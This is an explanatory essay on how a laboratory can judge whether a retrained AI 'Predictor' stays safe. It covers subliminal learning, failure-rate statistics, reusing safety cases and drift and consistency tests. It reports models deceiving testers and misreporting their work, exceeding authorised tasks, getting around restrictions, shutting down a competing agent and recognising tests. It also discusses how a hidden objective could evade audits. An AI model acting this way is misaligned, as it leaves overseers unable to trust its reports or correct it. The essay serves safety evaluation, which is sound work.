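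These experiments used models that answer as an assistant, and some of the training rewarded their behaviour. A Predictor has no assistant persona and receives no such rewards. Contextualization would also record bad advice as something a named person said. The results are therefore weak evidence that new records would make a Predictor pursue harmful aims.

They are better evidence that the laboratory should also test subjects the new records don't cover. A broad change is sometimes correct, however. If the new records show that a research group invented its data, the Predictor should also become less confident in that group's other papers.

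### What if the old version helps to train the new one?

A laboratory might use its January network to write summaries, label records or filter data for the April run. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this could pass on more than the visible content.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. They told one language model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers the teacher produced. The student sometimes acquired the trait, although the data contained no explicit mention of it.

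A short calculation shows why it could matter that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose both start from θ₀ and the teacher has moved a small distance to θ₀ + Δ. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

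ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive step size

The component of this change along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, does not move along Δ at all, whatever the inputs are about. If the student had started from different weights than the teacher, the difference in their outputs would mostly reflect the different starting points, and this argument would not apply.

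The calculation holds only for small changes, and it does not show that a student will change enough to acquire a recognisable trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, this risk may be much lower with full retraining.

The experiments used instruction-tuned models whose traits came from a prompt, so they do not show that a hidden goal would pass between two Predictors. But the calculation applies to any network trained by gradient descent, and a check for suspicious words would not detect the effect. If the April run starts from fresh random weights, the two networks no longer share the starting point that the calculation depends on.

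A network trained from new starting weights can still copy an earlier network's errors through its training data. Suppose the January network underestimates the danger of a toxin, and the laboratory uses its estimate as the correct label. The April network will learn the wrong number whatever its starting weights. The laboratory could reduce this risk by recording the estimate as the January network's output rather than as the correct value.

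### Should the April run start from the January weights?

LawZero's design requires random starting weights. A developer might still be tempted to continue training from the old weights, since that would usually take less computation and produce a network more like its predecessor.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this resemblance in their character-level models. They trained some models together for part of a run and then separately, with the remaining data in different orders. The disagreement they lost, compared with fully independent runs, was approximately:

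share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × s^0.445

Here s is the share of training the models had in common. Models that separated halfway through training showed about 63% less disagreement. The formula gives a reduction of about 82% for models that separate with a tenth of the run left.

These figures are only a rough guide to what would happen in April, when the network would also train on new records. Runs that start from the same weights can also behave differently. The 100 BERT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, yet their accuracy on the swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%.

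If the retrained model closely resembles the old one, it is easier to see what the new data changed, including inside the network. Training from scratch removes much of this advantage, because many small differences between the two models will have nothing to do with the new data.

The resemblance can also hide errors. Two networks that share most of their training are likely to share many faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

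**Example: a flaw that survives in the old weights**

In an invented example, the January network gives a 2% risk of serious harm from a class of toxins, while the posterior gives 30%. The new records do not mention these toxins, so if the laboratory continues training from the January weights, the training may do little to correct the estimate. The April network also gives 2%, and a comparison of the two networks shows no change.

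If the laboratory starts from random weights, the April network might learn the correct estimate. Somebody would then investigate the jump from 2% to 30%. But the new network might underestimate a different danger that the January network had estimated correctly.

Some evidence suggests that features of an early network persist through later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces cognitive biases in language models largely to pretraining, although the strength of the biases varied moderately across three fine-tuning seeds. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Neither result shows a hidden goal surviving retraining.

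For a Scientist AI, retraining from scratch looks safer than continuing from the old weights. The new model is somewhat harder to compare with the old one, but it will have an old flaw only if training produces that flaw again. A flaw caused by the data or the training code could still return in every fresh run.

### A successor that did worse in safety tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already in use. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company's own testing showed more deceptive behaviour in the new model than in its predecessor. The new model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised.

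Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the newer version did worse than the previous one in two safety evaluations, but that the original report did not name the evaluations. Without the names or scores, outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model also improved in one respect, because it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, which Mint explains as a choice between persistence and avoiding unauthorised actions. The decline may therefore have come from what OpenAI was training the model to do, so the case is not clear evidence of variation by chance.

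GPT-6.1 Astra was an agent built to plan and use software tools with little supervision, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* points out. A Predictor takes no actions, so it cannot exceed its authority in the same way, and it is not trained to persist with tasks. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often a retrained Predictor would become unsafe. But it shows that a developer can improve one quality of a model while making it less safe, and that tests on the new version can reveal this before release.

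## Which evidence about an old version still counts for the new one?

OpenAI discovered the decline in GPT-6.1 Astra by testing the new model directly. A laboratory that retrains often will want to avoid repeating every test, and it already has months of results for its January network. Evidence transfer means using test results or analyses of one version to support a claim about another. It always requires a premise connecting the two versions, and doubt about that premise limits how much the old results can support the new claim.

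### How much do failure-free tests support?

Suppose a version fails on a fraction p of queries. For a Predictor, a failure might be a harm estimate so low that the Scaffold releases an answer it should have withheld. The chance that N independent queries produce no failure is:

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N tests falls to 5% when pN reaches ln 20, which is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in N tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

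The rule assumes that the test queries are a random sample of what people will ask, that the results are independent, and that the tester can recognise a failure. Recognising failures is difficult with a Predictor because nobody can compute the posterior, so the tester has to use questions whose answers are known from elsewhere, such as the measured toxicity of a compound that the developer kept out of the training data.

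**Example: 300,000 old tests and 3,000 new ones**

The January network has answered 300,000 test queries without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. The laboratory has so far run only 3,000 queries on the April network, also without a failure. These support only a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

From other evidence, the laboratory is 90% sure that the April network is no worse than the January one. To combine this with the 95% confidence in the January figure, we treat that confidence as a probability too. This is a simplification, because a confidence level describes how often a testing method misleads, and turning it into a probability requires a prior. The April network can exceed 1 in 100,000 only if the January network did (at most 5%) or if the April network is worse (at most 10%). The old figure therefore holds for the April network with a probability of at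 least 85%, whether or not the two possibilities are related.

Millions more tests of the January network could reduce the 5% almost to zero, but the 10% would remain. The laboratory can never guarantee more than 90% with this argument, so it would need more evidence about the April network to exceed that figure.

Even 90% may be hard to justify on unfamiliar questions, where McCoy's BERT copies differed so widely.

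Doubts also accumulate if the laboratory compares each version only with the one before. If each retraining adds another 10 percentage points of doubt, the guarantee falls to 75% after the second retraining, 45% after the fifth and nothing by the tenth. Small tolerances accumulate too. If "no worse" allows 10% more failures each time, weekly retraining could multiply the failure rate by about 140 in a year. Comparing every version directly with the January network avoids both problems, although the comparison gets harder as the datasets become less alike.

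### What can the laboratory gain by combining old and new tests?

Engineers face the same problem when they replace safety-critical software. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) treat it formally in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*. They start from a probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, based on its record, and the assessor's confidence that the new system is at least as reliable. The 2020 work also covers a system that moves to a new environment, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes. Both changes could happen in April, when a new network may also receive different questions.

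Littlewood and colleagues warn against taking the old system's distribution as the starting point for the new system and then updating it with new tests. The result can be too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better.

In an invented example, the laboratory gives the January network a 90% chance of having a failure rate of one in 100,000 queries and a 10% chance of having a rate of one in 100. The April network is certainly no worse, and in the bad case it would fail only once in 1,000 queries. It then passes 1,000 tests.

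If the laboratory starts from the January distribution, those tests practically rule out the bad case, since a network that fails once in 100 queries would almost never pass them all. The estimated chance that the next query fails is then about 1 in 100,000. But the improvement made the remaining fault harder to detect, and a network that fails once in 1,000 queries would pass all the tests 37% of the time. With the correct starting distribution, the estimated chance of failure on the next query is about 1 in 20,000, five times as high.

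An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior distribution, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) points out. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies this approach to the chance that software will run without failure in future. The table applies the same reasoning to the April network, with the 85% from the example as the only prior belief and the 3,000 failure-free queries as the tests.

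| Claim about the April network | Before the new tests | After 3,000 failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | At least 85% | At least 85% |
| The failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | At least 85% | At least 99% |
| The next query fails | At most 15% | At most about 1 in 33,000 |
| The next 10,000 queries all succeed | At least 77% | At least 83% |

Before the tests, the remaining 15% might represent a network that fails on every query. The tests rule that out. The worst remaining case for the chance that the next query fails is a failure rate of about 1 in 2,700. That rate is high enough to matter, but a network with it would still pass all 3,000 tests about a third of the time.

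The first row does not improve, because the 15% might represent a failure rate just above 1 in 100,000, which 3,000 tests can't distinguish from 1 in 100,000. Old evidence combined with a modest number of new tests can therefore rule out large declines. To confirm a very low failure rate with more confidence than the transferred 85%, the laboratory needs either far more tests or a better reason to think the new version is no worse.

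### Why might hidden agency escape these calculations?

The calculations treat every query as an independent draw from real use, and even ordinary faults can break that assumption. Suppose the 300,000 January queries are 3,000 questions, each paraphrased 100 times, and the paraphrases of a question always succeed or fail together. The tests then support only an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate.

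When an assessor doubts that tests are independent, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* recommends using a broader statistical model that allows for dependence and taking the most pessimistic result. Such methods still need tests that resemble real use, and hidden agency in the world model could make the tests differ from it.

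A network with a hidden objective might give correct answers on the kinds of questions testers ask and distorted ones elsewhere. Suppose the tests never include a certain kind of question, which makes up a share s of real use. The failure rate in use could then be as high as about:

3/N + s

If s is 1%, no number of tests can bring the limit below 1%. The premise that the new version is no worse has the same problem if the laboratory based its 90% on the two networks' test results, because both networks could have passed while one had a hidden objective.

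Some language models show signs of recognising tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model it released in July, reports elevated evaluation awareness, though less than in some other recent models. Anthropic responded by basing tests on real sessions and its own code, and considers it unlikely that the awareness significantly undermined its conclusions. This is weak evidence about a Predictor, which is neither an assistant nor an agent. However, a date or the standard wording of a test question could still distinguish a test from real use.

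The 300,000 queries also count as only one sample for estimating how often training produces hidden agency, because they were all run on one set of weights from one training run. If the laboratory had audited 20 earlier versions and found no hidden agency in any, that would support a rate below about 14% per run. If the audits would miss half the cases of hidden agency, the limit rises to about 28%. Both figures assume that the runs are independent.

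Bengio and colleagues argue that the harms they consider would require many errors, which would make testing more useful. If a dangerous network had to answer 1% of real queries wrongly, a random sample of 300 would include at least one wrong answer 95% of the time. The laboratory could draw such a sample from actual user queries, but it would have to establish the right answers to detect the errors.

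### Which parts of a safety case can the laboratory reuse?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to one system and its deployment context. The April version therefore needs its own safety case, but the laboratory does not have to write all of it from scratch.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. These are reusable modules, so a developer can keep the structure and replace the claims and evidence. For a retrained Predictor, it would help to record next to each claim what its evidence describes: the training code, the dataset, the weights, the rules on use, or other claims. When one of these changes, the laboratory could then mark every claim that depends on it.

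**Example: marking the January safety case**

| Claim | What it depends on | What the laboratory does in April |
|---|---|---|
| A. Training never favoured a network for the effects of its answers | Training code; log of the run | Keeps the review of the unchanged code; checks the new log |
| B. The guardrail would be adequate with a perfect network | Dataset; guardrail threshold; expected use | Repeats the analysis with the new data |
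| C. Harm estimates are accurate on measurements kept out of training | Weights; test questions | Tests the new network |
| D. Only approved staff can ask about toxins | Access rules and the code that enforces them | Keeps the claim if neither has changed |
| E. The version is safe enough to rank hypotheses in a closed laboratory | Claims A to D | Reviews the conclusion after renewing A, B and C |

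A marked claim may still be true, but somebody has to check it again. The laboratory can collect new evidence or explain in writing why the change does not matter.

Claim C also shows that the laboratory may need to change an old test before reusing it. If the new records contain the toxicity measurements that the January test relied on, the April network may have learned the answers in training. A high score would then be weak evidence that its estimates for other compounds are accurate. Tools that read a network's internal activity also need checking, because a tool fitted to the January weights may not work on the April ones.

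The laboratory should also update the marks when it learns something new about the evidence itself. Suppose a tester finds that a network with a deliberately planted fault still scores well on the calibration test. The laboratory must then reopen every claim that relied on the test, including those about the January network, even though no version has changed.

Lee and colleagues propose software that would do much of this bookkeeping. One component would update the safety case after every design change or test, and a registry would keep approved versions so that oversight bodies could trace the differences. The proposal builds on earlier work on dynamic safety cases, which link claims to current measurements so that the case changes with the system. Their example is a system that evaluates government tenders, so the approach is still only a proposal for world models.

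They also describe two ways of arguing from an earlier version. A developer can argue that two previous versions have been in safe use for over a year and that the new one does at least as well on the same safety tests. The developer can also argue by analogy, for example when only the interface of a medical diagnosis tool has changed. Lee and colleagues caution that the first argument depends on how well the tests represent real use, and that the analogy weakens as the systems diverge. Retraining a Predictor from new random weights keeps the architecture but replaces every weight, so the analogy supports claims about the architecture much better than claims about its answers.

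Some developers also need a safety case before training begins. In August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI discussed such safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

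Before a training run starts, there are no new weights to test, so the safety case can rest only on the recipe, the controls around the run, and experience with earlier versions. A Predictor without tools has fewer ways to cause harm during training than the agents OpenAI was testing, so its developer can probably leave more of the safety case until the network is trained.

### How does Anthropic argue from one model to the next?

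Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release and, less often, a risk report that covers all its models. Each system card explains how the new model changes the latest overall risk assessment. The 2026 documents therefore contain several arguments that use evidence about one model to assess its successor, all of them about language models that can act as agents.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions as "very low but not negligible". It gave later models similar ratings. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

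For Opus 5 in July, Anthropic based the same rating on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and behaved no more worryingly, and that its ability to act covertly gave no reason to be less confident. Some of the evidence came from monitored use inside the company, where Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions, or did something similar, in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had about the same rate. These rates include only behaviour that the monitoring can detect.

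The comparison also let Anthropic do less testing. It concluded that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5 in biology and chemistry, so it ran only automated tests in those areas. It left out both the sessions in which experts try to obtain dangerous help and the trials that measure how much the model helps people.

Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic therefore relied partly on other evidence, including a 24-hour protein-design project with a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other.

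Three runs are a small sample, and the early snapshot had different weights from the released model. If later training had fixed the snapshot's tendency to get stuck while checking its own work, the released model might have done much better. Anthropic took a risk by omitting the resource-intensive tests, because they might have shown whether the comparison was right.

Anthropic (2026) had made a similar argument in May, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more capable model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the decision to apply the earlier model's risk profile to Opus 4.8 without a new risk report. It argues that the reassurance sometimes goes further than the evidence, partly because AI judges that closely resembled Opus 4.8 carried out the alignment tests.

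The criticism seems fair where the claim is about behaviour. If a new model is less capable than its predecessor, it probably can't do greater harm, but it may still be more inclined to misbehave. The blogger thezvi adds in *Claude Opus 4.8* that a record without disasters is only modest evidence of safety if capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. The premise that each version is no more dangerous than the last would then become less plausible over time.

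#### Why did the rating change from "very low" to "low"?

In an August risk report, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* also points to controlled experiments, including one in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

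Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the August rating, which was higher than the one Opus 5 had received in July. The rating stayed higher even though Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Anthropic had become less sure of evidence about earlier models, and that doubt also applied to the new one.

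The argument's structure helps explain how one discovery can affect so many models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment across a wide range of situations. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, an analysis of the training process, and tests of the current models. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also used experience with earlier models as evidence.

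*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic trained the new ones in similar ways and would have noticed severe misalignment in the old ones. Tests of the new models also depend on Anthropic's ability to notice it. Suppose each of these two sources of evidence would miss severe misalignment 20% of the time. If they were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that a misaligned model could conceal the problem from both, the figure rises to about 14%.

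The August report lists as a limitation that models' capabilities or behaviour could change suddenly as they grow. Such a change would weaken the argument from earlier models even if Anthropic had understood those models perfectly. A laboratory that retrains a Predictor without changing its size would avoid sudden changes caused by growth, but new data could still cause others.

The size of the audit limits what good scores can show. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it contains roughly 2,000 scenarios. If none had produced a serious failure, the 3/N rule would support a serious-failure rate below about 1 in 670 for scenarios of the same kind. Anthropic's scenarios are simulations, so that figure would not apply directly to real use.

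Ratings such as "low" and "very low" are also hard to combine with test results. Anthropic mixed up the two in the summary of its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later corrected "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment (Anthropic, 2026). If the laboratory expressed its own claims as probabilities, it could calculate how much a doubt about the January network should lower its confidence in the April one.

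METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both risk reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer with that access can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence Anthropic describes, but cannot rerun the tests behind a comparison between two models.

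## How can the answers of two versions be compared?

A laboratory that has both networks can give them the same questions and investigate any differences in their answers. Software engineers call this differential testing. It needs adapting for a Predictor, because new data should change some of the answers.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company DIGITAL tested C compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The engineers could generate millions of test programs, but working out the correct result of each was impractical, so they gave every program to several compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, someone checked that compiler for a bug.

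When a company replaces a compiler, it can compare the new compiler's results with the old one's. This flags every difference, whether or not the new result is correct. Gulzar, Zhu and Han explain in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that Google's engineers also run two versions of a program on the same input.

The laboratory can use its January network in the same way, since nobody can compute the posterior that would show which answers are right. Random characters tested only the outermost part of a compiler, so McKeeman's team wrote software that generated valid programs. The laboratory would likewise need to test with well-formed factual claims that have plausible context.

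The team also shortened each test program that exposed a difference. Their software removed a piece, ran the program again, and kept the shorter version if the difference remained. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, and often took 10,000 or more compiler runs. If two Predictors disagreed about a compound when given 40 records as context, the laboratory could remove records in the same way to find the ones that the disagreement depended on.

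Most of the bugs McKeeman's team found were in the comparison compilers, not in DIGITAL's own. So if the January and April networks disagree, the January network may have been wrong.

The method works well for compilers because usable ones rarely disagree. Two Predictors would disagree slightly on almost every question, partly because of chance in training and partly because of the new records, so the laboratory has to know how large a change to expect.

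### How far should an answer move?

Bayes' rule gives the expected change. For a claim *y* and new records E:

new odds = old odds × P(E | y, old data) / P(E | not y, old data)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the new records are if the claim is true than if it is false.

**Example: an answer that moved the wrong way**

The January network gives a 20% probability that a compound damages the liver, so the odds are 1:4. The new records are three times as likely if the compound damages the liver as if it doesn't. The odds should therefore rise to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

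The April network gives 8%. In log-odds, the laboratory expected −0.29 and got −2.44, an unexplained gap of about 2.2. Comparing the answer only with January's 20% would have shown a difference of just 1.1, which someone might have taken for an ordinary update. If the April answer had stayed at 20%, that comparison would have shown no difference, although the answer would have been 1.1 lower than expected.

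The gap does not show which network is wrong. If the correct figure in January was 3%, evidence with a ratio of three would raise it to about 8%, and the April network would have corrected an old error.

The likelihood ratio can be hard to estimate. A statistician can often calculate it for a single clinical trial from the design and the results, but estimating it for three months of scientific literature is much harder, partly because the records overlap. If two papers report the same trial and the laboratory counts both, it will multiply the odds by nine instead of three and expect a probability of 69%.

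The laboratory could avoid a separate estimate by putting the new records into the January network's context and asking the question again. The answer should be close to the one the April network gives without those records in its context. This works only if the records fit within the query limit and the January network weighs them properly.

Evidence on whether trained models can weigh records properly comes from language models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces a measure that compares a model's actual updates with those expected under Bayes' theorem, and applies it to models that had only been pretrained. Such models are closer to a Predictor than chatbots are.

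*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in their context. They did far better when they could reason at length and run code. One test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins, measurements and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the right answer and the models could not have memorised it. Modern reasoning models calculated the simpler posteriors exactly and, with code, closely approximated those with no exact formula.

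That result suggests the arithmetic works, but the researchers had specified how likely each measurement was for each kind of protein. A laboratory working with real papers would have to estimate those probabilities first.

A rough estimate can still be useful. If the laboratory trusts its ratio of three only to within a factor of two, the April answer should lie between 27% and 60%. An answer of 8% would still be about 1.5 below the bottom of that range in log-odds, so it would be worth investigating.

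### Do many answers drift in one direction?

A network could lower thousands of harm estimates, each by too little to stand out. The laboratory can look for this without estimating likelihood ratios.

A rational forecaster expects her future estimate to equal, on average, her current one. If she expects her estimate to be higher next month, she already has a reason to raise it today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

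The liver example shows how it works. Suppose a test will be positive 60% of the time if the compound damages the liver and 20% of the time if it does not. Starting from 20%, there is a 28% chance of a positive result, which would raise the estimate to 43%, and a 72% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 11%. The average is:

0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) builds statistical tests on this property. The tests need only the sequence of beliefs, so the tester does not have to know what the news was or how strong.

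**Example: 400 harm estimates that fall together**

The laboratory asks both networks 400 questions about unrelated harms. The April estimates are 0.5 percentage points lower on average, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the changes are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.15 points. The average fall is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

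The result depends heavily on the questions being unrelated. A new safety rule for laboratories, for instance, could justifiably lower many estimates at once. If each pair of changes had a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, so a fall of 0.5 points would not be unusual. The laboratory should choose questions from different fields and repeat the test over several retrainings, since each retraining adds only one batch of news.

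The test should also use probabilities rather than log-odds, even though the guardrail uses log-odds. In the liver example, the average probability stays at 20% but the average log-odds falls by about 0.19, so correct updating would look like drift if the test used log-odds.

Questions with deadlines can cause false alarms as well. In the 2019 working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. His estimated chance of winning should rise slightly each day without a gaffe and drop sharply if one occurs. Similarly, the estimated chance of an accident before December should fall a little each month without one. In a sample of such questions in which no accident happened, the estimates would fall steadily even if every one were correct.

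To limit such errors, they suggest using their main test only if the squared changes in belief add up to at least 3. Many harm estimates are close to zero and change very little. If each estimate changed by one percentage point, it would take 30,000 estimates to reach that total.

The main test compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in belief, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability, and it is greatest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the liver example, both are about 0.020. A forecaster who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain moves too much.

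Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified.

Excess movement in a retrained Predictor's answers could help measure the noise in training. If each version adds an independent random error with variance σ², the expected excess is 2σ² per retraining. An average excess of 0.0008 would then suggest a typical error of about 2 percentage points. The laboratory could compare this estimate with the differences between repeated runs on the same data.

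These tests can miss a network that ignores evidence. If a forecaster overlooks a report, her beliefs still match those of a rational person who never received it. A Predictor that failed to learn from new evidence of danger could pass for the same reason, so the laboratory also needs the likelihood-ratio check on important questions.

Researchers have applied similar tests to language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket to test whether models hold on to their earlier views as they reason. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which modern models violated the martingale property. Both papers track beliefs within a single model, so they provide only indirect evidence of how the tests would perform across retrainings.

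### Do the answers fit together?

The laboratory can also check whether a network's answers to related questions are consistent. For example, the probabilities it gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten such rules on language models, including OpenAI's o1-mini.

They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. They counted an inconsistency as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. They also compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. A high positive correlation means that more inconsistent models also tend to be less accurate.

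| Rule | How often o1-mini violated it | Correlation between inconsistency and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58% and 52% | 0.60 and −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56% and 53% | 0.57 and 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% and 18% | 0.51 and 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% and 66% | 0.92 and 0.71 |

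The first figure in each cell is for questions from forecasting sites, and the second is for questions the team generated from news articles. Of the four rules, the one about conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy on both sets. The negation rule was unreliable, since on the news questions the more inconsistent models tended to be slightly more accurate. The correlations come from a small group of models, and part of the effect may be that better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

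o1-mini dates from 2024, so its violation rates are a poor guide to current models. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) still describes inconsistency as the rule when language models receive each question separately. A Predictor would also answer each question separately, because it keeps no memory between them.

Consistency checks are useful for comparing versions because they require neither the right answers nor a likelihood ratio. They also work for events far in the future. Paleka's team, for example, published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. If the April network violated the conditional-probability rule twice as often as the January one on questions about toxins, the laboratory would have a clear reason to investigate.

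A good consistency score is much weaker evidence than a bad one. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives 50% to every question would pass several of the checks. They also built a system that adjusted a model's answers to satisfy chosen rules. The adjusted answers were more consistent on those rules, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues describe the Scientist AI's training as driven by removing inconsistencies, so a trained Predictor might do well on the kinds of consistency rules used in training while remaining wrong about the world. The laboratory should keep some kinds of rules out of training and use them only for testing.

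It should also avoid repairing inconsistent answers by averaging them. Suppose a network gives a 30% risk of harm for one wording of a question and 2% for another. Reporting 16% for both would remove the inconsistency, but it would make the first answer less accurate if 30% was correct. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* argues that a good correction has to take into account the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast.

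### How small changes add up

Training is noisy, so the laboratory has to tolerate small differences. It might approve a new version if, after allowing for new evidence, no harm estimate is more than 0.1 in log-odds below the previous version's.

**Example: 20 approvals**

The January network estimates a 1% risk of harm from releasing an answer, and no later evidence is relevant to that risk. If the next version's log-odds are lower by the full 0.1, the estimate becomes about 0.91%, a change that hardly seems worth investigating. After 20 such reductions, the log-odds have fallen by 2 and the estimate is 0.14%.

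The guardrail may fail much sooner. If the estimated risk from releasing nothing stays at 0.3%, the January difference is about 1.2, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer. By the third new version the difference has fallen to about 0.9, so the Scaffold releases it.

Feng, Emerson and Simon call this gradual decline bio-creep in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be about as good as the previous one. They argue that the risk is higher for software because a developer can change it easily and often.

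In one simulation, a developer kept proposing updates to a diagnostic classifier. A version could lose up to five percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity if it improved in the other. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears.

In one simulation, each proposal was slightly worse overall than the version in use. In another, the proposals improved at first and then alternately worsened and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version.

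| Approval rule | Proposals that slowly got worse | Proposals that improved, then alternated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each new version only with the latest one allowed sensitivity to fall by about seven points. Comparing with a fixed reference, the first version, prevented this. In the second simulation, however, the first version was poor, so later versions could lose much of what earlier ones had gained and still pass. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

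The simulations support comparing each version with a fixed early one as well as with its predecessor. The laboratory should also set a limit on the total change. In the example, a limit of 0.5 on the total change since January would have stopped the decline at the sixth new version.

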